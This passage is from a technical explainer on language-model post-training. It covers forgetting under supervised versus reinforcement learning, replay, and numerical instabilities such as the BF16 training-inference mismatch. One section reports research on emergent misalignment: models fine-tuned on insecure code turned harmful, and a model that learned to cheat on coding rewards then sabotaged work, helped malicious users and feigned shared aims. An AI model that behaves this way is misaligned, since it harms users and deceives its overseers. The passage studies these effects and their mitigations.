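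The usual description of the two KL directions seems to predict the opposite result. Penalised reinforcement learning uses reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and so might abandon old behaviour for new, while the forward KL of supervised learning should cover both. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, using a target distribution with one peak at −3 for old knowledge and another at 3.5 for the new task.

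The learner was first a single bell curve, which started close to the old peak and had to leave it to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. In this case, reverse KL did lose more of the old peak, as is usually expected.

Chen and colleagues then gave the learner two bell curves, one near the old peak and the other at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL also took probability away from the first curve, reducing the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Its training data came only from the new peak, so keeping probability on the old one did nothing to lower its loss. This second simulation is the better analogy for a language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour. But reverse KL also began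 to cause forgetting when they moved the new peak further from the learner's second curve.

### Evidence that on-policy data is the cause

Besides using on-policy data, GRPO weights replies by their advantage and often includes a KL penalty, either of which could explain why it forgets less. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same trade-off, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried plain REINFORCE without an advantage estimate. With it, the Llama model gained only 7.5 points on Countdown, compared with 60.4 under GRPO, but still forgot nothing.

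Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the data from the use of wrong answers by comparing four methods on chemistry questions.

| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference method related to DPO |
| The model's own samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row forgot less than the two in the top row. Whether a method used wrong answers made little difference.

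One result is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation. Chen and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt from the initial model and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. These replies come from π⁺, the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. But after training on MMLU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 when trained with GRPO. Five samples represent a distribution poorly, and training on them repeatedly can make a model copy those replies. This could explain the loss, but the experiment doesn't test it.

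Collecting new replies from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) removed most or all of the forgetting seen with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was similar or higher. On-policy data therefore doesn't have to be perfectly up to date to help.

### Replaying old data

Developers can also prevent forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, which researchers call replay. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed this with the two-peak model of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the learner already represents both peaks correctly and has to choose only the share β of its probability that goes to the old one. If the peaks don't overlap and all the training data come from the new peak, the supervised loss is

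−log(1 − β) + a constant

This is 1.39 above the constant at β = 0.75, 0.29 above it at β = 0.25, and equal to it at β = 0. The loss is therefore smallest when the learner drops the old behaviour completely, even though it can already reproduce that behaviour perfectly. If a share λ of the training data comes from the old peak, the best β is exactly λ, so replaying 10% old data keeps the old behaviour at a weight of 10%.

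For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analysed reverse KL to a target that already includes the old behaviour. The best policy gives the old behaviour the same share as the target does. Training on the new behaviour's peak also moves the old behaviour's peak very little if the two are far apart. The bound on this movement includes a factor of e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

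Replay helps with small batches here, though it doesn't change the best policy. If old behaviour makes up 1% of the policy's outputs, 53% of batches of 64 contain none of it. Replacing an average of 5% of each batch with old data lowers that to 2%. Weighting the samples to correct for the added data leaves the average gradient unchanged.

This comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning target includes old behaviour and the supervised target does not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) raises the same objection to a similar comparison, noting that forgetting depends on the target as well as the objective. The model here also has no prompts, whereas a language model can learn a new answer to one prompt without changing its answer to another. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting even when reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and therefore no fixed target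 of this kind.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget parts of the task it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked the success rate on each evaluation problem during training. In mathematics, the average success rate of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, a net gain of 10.7 points. Adding up the largest improvement seen on each problem gives 28.2 points, but the model had lost 17.5 of these by the end of training. As with Q-values, taking the best of several noisy measurements inflates these totals, so differences between methods are more reliable than the totals themselves.

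The prompts came from the same dataset, but the replies changed with the policy. To isolate the effect of this change, Shen and colleagues collected the successful replies from a GRPO run and used them for supervised training. They trained one model on the replies in their original order and another on the same replies shuffled. A Llama model trained on programming lost 12.4 points of its earlier improvements with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. The original order caused greater losses in all six combinations of model and task. On-policy data therefore has a drawback of its own, because the model stops training on replies that it no longer produces.

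Shen and colleagues then added replay to reinforcement learning. They stored correct replies and included a small supervised term to keep them probable, choosing more often from problems that had recently been difficult for the model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the lost improvement fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replay reduced such losses in seven of eight settings. The exception was a number puzzle on which ordinary reinforcement learning stopped improving early, so there was little improvement to lose. Replay raised accuracy there from 31.8% to 58.6%. However, if the checker accepts a wrong answer, replay will preserve that answer too.

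### Gentler supervised training

Some of the forgetting attributed to supervised learning comes from training too aggressively. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, with different learning rates and batch sizes. Lowering the learning rate and batch size from the settings that gave the highest tool-use score reduced that score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on earlier abilities.

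They also repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task too low, even after ten epochs. But their test used replies from the initial model, so the two results don't directly conflict.

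This weakens the claim that supervised learning must forget, but on-policy training can still have an advantage. Joshi and colleagues mainly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the example answer. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest total of new-task and old-task accuracy. In chemistry, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old ones, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On US bar-exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it too forgot badly at high ones.

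Most of the declines were on tasks that required writing a reply, such as programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores changed less. A model may therefore keep much of its knowledge but become worse at using it in a reply. The training loss on the new task and the size of the parameter changes were not useful for predicting these declines, so a developer has to test some old abilities during tuning. In these experiments, testing on three benchmarks led to the same choice of settings as testing on all nine.

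The source of the training answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-32B, a smaller Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model from Google. This is probably because the smaller Qwen model already answered more like Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside the training task, the fine-tuned Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

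### Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers often use both methods in sequence, so the second can change what the first damaged. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, studied this with a card game in which the model must make 24 from four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, to check whether the model could apply its arithmetic under a changed rule.

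Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised training and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but generally didn't exceed the early peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the changed-rule accuracy as percentages.

| Model | Early supervised peak | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
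|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

The first column suggests that reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability to generalise that the models had recently had, although the last two columns alone would suggest that it had taught them this ability. A likely reason for the loss and recovery is that many hands have several solutions. Supervised training raises the probability of the listed solution at the expense of the others, while reinforcement learning rewards any solution that works.

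In the main Llama experiment, the recovery happened only when reinforcement learning started from a supervised checkpoint that solved roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary hands. At much lower or higher success rates, nearly all attempts earn the same reward.

Jin, Luan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a public set of reasoning examples, then trained it on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its average score on six other benchmarks was 55.26 at its peak during supervised training, 51.11 at the end of it and 54.64 after reinforcement learning. The recovery varied by benchmark. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 67.14 to 65.71, then rose to 71.43. Instruction following fell from 61.37 to 52.13 and recovered only to 52.31.

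### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

In the forgetting experiments, models learned something useful and became worse at other things. A model can also learn something bad in one area and start to behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this after supervised fine-tuning on replies containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

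Two controls help to explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, so programming practice alone was not responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not produce it either. That code was still insecure, but writing it was a reasonable way to help the user. The model seems to have generalized a willingness to harm the user, which the original examples implied and the educational ones did not. General forgetting would not explain why the context of the code mattered.

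In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread from reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations but left problems in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating avoided the spread, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped, even though it still learned to cheat. This resembles the educational control of Betley and colleagues, where the context also made the same output innocent.

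The two experiments show that bad behaviour learned on one task can spread to others under either objective. They don't show which objective spreads it more, because the models, the bad behaviour, the amount of training and the source of the bad examples all differed. Betley and colleagues chose how much insecure code to include, whereas the cheating became more common as reinforcement learning rewarded it. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model to cheat in the same way, one by each method, until they cheated equally often, and then measure their behaviour on other tasks. Reinforcement learning caused small losses on benchmarks such as MMLU, but this doesn't show that it spreads bad behaviour less, since a model can keep all its knowledge and still use it to cause harm.

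## Why long reinforcement learning runs collapse

A reinforcement learning run can fail even if every reward is correct. Accuracy may rise for hundreds of steps and then fall, sometimes to almost zero. Errors in estimating the gradient from samples can cause this, as can flawed checkers and bootstrapped value estimates. A bad update changes the policy that generates the replies for the next update, so the damage can build up.

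### One score for a thousand tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ∇ log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. The policy gradient multiplies the whole sum by the reply's advantage, so a token that introduced an error gets the same multiplier as a token that had no effect on the argument. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, each token has its own target.

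Suppose a reply has 1,000 words, the policy chooses each word from two equally likely options, and only the first word affects the score. Replies with the right first word score 11 and the others score 10. Without a baseline, a reply with the right first word pushes the right word's logit by 11 × 0.5 = +5.5, and a reply with the wrong one pushes the same logit by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average push is +0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25. Averaging over 441 replies would bring the typical error of the average down to 0.25.

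With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The pushes become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which are both +0.25, so the noise on the first word disappears. It disappears completely only because the two options are equally likely.

The other 999 words still get random pushes of +0.25 or −0.25. These average out to zero over many replies, but in a single reply they form a vector about 32 times as long as the useful push. Averaged over 64 replies, that vector is still about four times as long. Supervised fine-tuning would push all 1,000 words towards their targets by 0.5 every time it used that example.

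### Importance ratios and clipping

Generating long replies is slow, so developers often split a large batch of replies into several mini-batches and take a gradient step on each. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each output by the ratio

ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

If the old policy gave an output a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, each sample of that output gets a weight of 1.5, the ratio of the new probability to the old. This weighting makes the average correct for the new policy, but the ratio for a whole reply is the product of its token ratios. If the new policy makes every token 1% more probable, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that reply would outweigh the rest of the batch. The 1% differences mostly cancel if they are randomly up or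 down, and the ratio then typically changes by a factor of about 1.4.

Most algorithms therefore use a separate ratio for each token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, explains when this works. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of the δs, as long as each δ is tiny. With δ = 0.0001 over 1,000 tokens, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With δ = 0.01 over the same number of tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

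PPO tries to keep the two policies close by clipping the ratios:

1. Sample replies from the old policy and store the probability of every token.
2. Compute the advantage A of each reply.
3. Before each update, compute ρ for every token under the current policy.
4. Adjust the policy to raise min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), where clip replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit.

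When ε = 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.40, an advantage of +1 makes the objective rise with the token's new probability up to 0.48. Above that, the objective is flat, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1, the objective is flat below 0.32.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose the token's advantage is −1 but its probability has risen to 0.60. Then ρ is 1.5, and the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still has a gradient, so training can lower the probability again.

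Clipping only removes a token's own contribution to the gradient. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the policy can still move outside the limits and that clipping does not constrain tokens that were never sampled. Clipping still helps prevent collapse, though. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with two or four gradient steps per batch, the runs without clipping collapsed early.

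### A collapse caused by rounding

Even with one step per batch, the probabilities used for sampling can differ from those used for training. Developers usually generate replies with fast inference software, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can give different probabilities even with identical parameters. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

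The disagreement starts because sampling and training software add numbers in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded. Most large models compute in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, and rounding each time, gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. These differences accumulate over the network's layers and the reply's tokens.

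In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from problems that a model could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% training accuracy. They sampled 40 replies to each problem in a mathematics dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained with eight replies per problem and four gradient steps per batch, using two different software packages.

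With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one package and 84% in the other, and then collapsed. Before each collapse, the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs grew, until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other.

The researchers then switched both programs to FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers than BF16 but has eight times the precision. In a test before training, the switch made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. The untrained model scored about the same on benchmarks in either format, so the switch alone did not make it better at mathematics.

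| Format and method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with capped token ratios | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| BF16, GRPO that discards replies with a large overall ratio | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, plain policy gradient with importance ratios | 99% | Stable |

The stable BF16 method also scored lower on AIME 2024 than the FP16 method, with 34% compared with 39%. With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. Training in BF16 while sampling in 32-bit precision was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

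### Is the mismatch the cause?

Changing the number format affects more than the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch's effect by using sampling software that reproduces the training software's probabilities bit for bit. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with REINFORCE, taking one step per batch, improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching software, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

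They also trained a smaller model with GRPO on the problems Qi and colleagues had selected. With matching software, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With ordinary software, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The usual estimate of the KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so a developer who monitored only this estimate would have missed the early decline.

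The paired runs differed only in the mismatch, so the mismatch caused these collapses. But the mismatch also depends on how training proceeds. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that collapsed at around step 300, even in FP16. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. If the mismatch were only a fixed amount of rounding noise, the learning rate shouldn't have affected it. The researchers suggest that large, noisy updates move the parameters into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

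Their argument for a lower learning rate starts from a standard inequality. If the gradient estimate is correct on average, has a true length g and a noise variance V, and η is the learning rate, then

average improvement per step ≥ η (1 − Lη/2) g² − (Lη²/2) V

where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. Progress is roughly proportional to η and the noise penalty to η², so a smaller step loses less to noise. Set L = 1, g² = 1 and V = 16, roughly the ratio of noise to signal in the 1,000-word example with 64 replies. The inequality then guarantees progress for η below 0.12. If the policy has learned most of the task and g² has fallen to 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.012. A learning rate that works early in a run can therefore be too high later.

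Zhang and colleagues found a warning sign roughly 200 steps before the collapse, when the length of the replies jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the gradient error from the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the reply length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as large. The square arises for much the same reason as in the bound for behaviour cloning.

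They stabilised training by repeatedly halving the learning rate, down to a tenth of its initial value. Halving it every 125 or 204 steps worked for the 4-billion-parameter model, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. Their rule sets the interval between halvings to 1.8 times the step at which reply length jumps, but it is based on two models from the same family.

It isn't clear why FP16 was enough for Qi and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues, who used a different model and dataset. Capping token ratios prevented the collapse in the main experiment in *Beyond Precision* but only delayed it in the FP16 study. Training can fail even on a very easy task. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a small Qwen model that should have learned to write shorter replies within a few steps, but didn't with the software's default precision.

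### Correcting the ratio without adding too much noise

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. For each token, they use only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they choose. Zheng and colleagues separate each token's importance ratio into two factors:

training probability now / sampling probability then = (training probability then / sampling probability then) × (training probability now / training probability then)

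The first factor is the mismatch between the programs, and the second is the change in the policy since sampling. PPO's clipping limits only the second. In its tests, the Qwen team sampled in 8-bit precision to make the mismatch large. Training collapsed rapidly without the first factor, even with one step per batch, and stayed stable when it was included. With several steps per batch, stability also required "routing replay", which makes the model reuse the experts recorded earlier.

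A drawback of routing replay is that it trains the model with experts the router might no longer select. Replaying the sampler's experts did not improve performance with one step per batch, but with four or eight steps it worked better than replaying the experts selected by the training software.

Exact correction can add enough noise to harm training. Li and Liu (2025) explain that a mismatch can do harm through bias, which pushes the policy towards the wrong solution, and through variance, which stalls training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ratios in a trained mixture-of-experts model. A few were so large that exact correction raised the upper bound on the gradient's noise to more than 20 times its value without correction.

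A fixed cap on the ratio reduces this noise but affects some tokens more than others. If p is the token's probability in the training software and ε is the difference in log-odds between the two programs (not PPO's clipping limit), the mismatch ratio is

k = p + (1 − p) e^ε

For ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.55 for one with p = 0.10. A cap of 2 would change only the second ratio, although the difference between the programs, ε, is the same for both tokens. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for more probable tokens. Their method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

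### Loss of diversity

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

In many reinforcement learning runs, the policy's entropy falls until it almost always writes the same things. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17. Entropy collapse is different from a collapse in accuracy, since a model with very low entropy can still be right most of the time.

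*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens in correct replies that the model already finds very probable. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Raising the first to 0.95 reduces the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while raising the second to 0.20 increases it to 0.50. The model samples the first token nine times as often, so if both lead to correct replies, most of the updates reduce entropy. In the *UloRL* experiments, excluding the very probable tokens from training made entropy rise.

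Some simpler remedies are unreliable. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays entropy collapse without preventing it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed-weight entropy term to the objective isn't enough either. A common remedy is to raise only PPO's upper clipping limit, for example from 1.20 to 1.28, so that rare tokens can gain more probability in each round of updates.

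Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean a better model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared batches of 768 and 2,048 replies. Entropy fell almost identically in the two runs, but the model trained with larger batches did much better on other benchmarks. A gradual fall in entropy therefore seems normal, though a sudden one is more worrying. A sudden fall accompanied the collapse when Zheng and colleagues left out the mismatch correction.

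### When all outputs score alike

Training can also stall when the policy's outputs all get similar scores. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the success rate is p, the expected push on the right answer is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. A 2023 theorem extends this to language models and other rewards. The expected-reward gradient on a prompt vanishes as the variance of its rewards goes to zero, even if the policy is far from optimal.

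*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from a single gradient to the whole course of training. It proves that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

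A reward model can rank every output correctly and still be a poor training signal. Suppose three equally likely outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is a perfect ranking. Another scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, reversing the two worse outputs. The initial gradient on the best output's logit is one third of the difference between its score and the average score, which is 0.003 with the first model and 0.167 with the second. The best output's probability therefore starts rising 50 times faster with the less accurate model.

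Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would remove the difference in this example. Rescaling would not help if the reward model used most of its range to distinguish outputs that the policy almost never produces. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small scoring errors along with small differences between scores.

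In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy reward with a higher variance could work better than the true reward. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model can quickly push the policy in the wrong direction.

Training can also stall in this way when replies become less diverse, since nearly identical replies usually get the same score. When Khatri and colleagues excluded from the loss any question whose replies all had the same reward, the model reached a higher final success rate. Permanently dropping each question once the model had answered it correctly at least 90% of the time also raised the final success rate.

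### Runs whose results can be predicted

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which training choices remain stable in long runs. They fitted the success rate R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For their standard run, with A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542, the formula gives 90% of the total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

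Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest part, predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the success rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

Some changes slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling:

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain |
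|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer replies | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Judging from repeated runs, the margin of error for the ceiling is about 0.02, so a method that looks better in a short run can do worse in the end.

The researchers' initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of replies were cut off for being too long. In the stable runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, this share stayed below 5% for most of training. Computing the network's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampling and training, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. The higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once combined with their other changes, but it still helped the larger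 model.

These predictions are for new problems from the training dataset, and they work only for methods that stay stable, because the early part of a curve can't reveal a collapse that hasn't begun. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that extrapolating to twice the compute was reliable in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning. In those two areas, the S-shaped curve and a straight line in log C both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so a good fit early in a run doesn't show that performance will level off.

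### Instability in supervised training

Supervised training can fail for numerical reasons too. In FP16, numbers above about 66,000 overflow, and very small gradients, such as 10⁻⁸, round to zero. Developers can keep small gradients from rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, before computing the gradients, and dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. If a gradient overflows, the software lowers the factor.

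BF16 made this unnecessary because it covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, and it became the standard for training large models. Its low precision matters less in supervised training, where the target answers are fixed and the training software computes all the probabilities it needs. In reinforcement learning, a rounding error can change both the reply the model samples and the probability training assigns to it.
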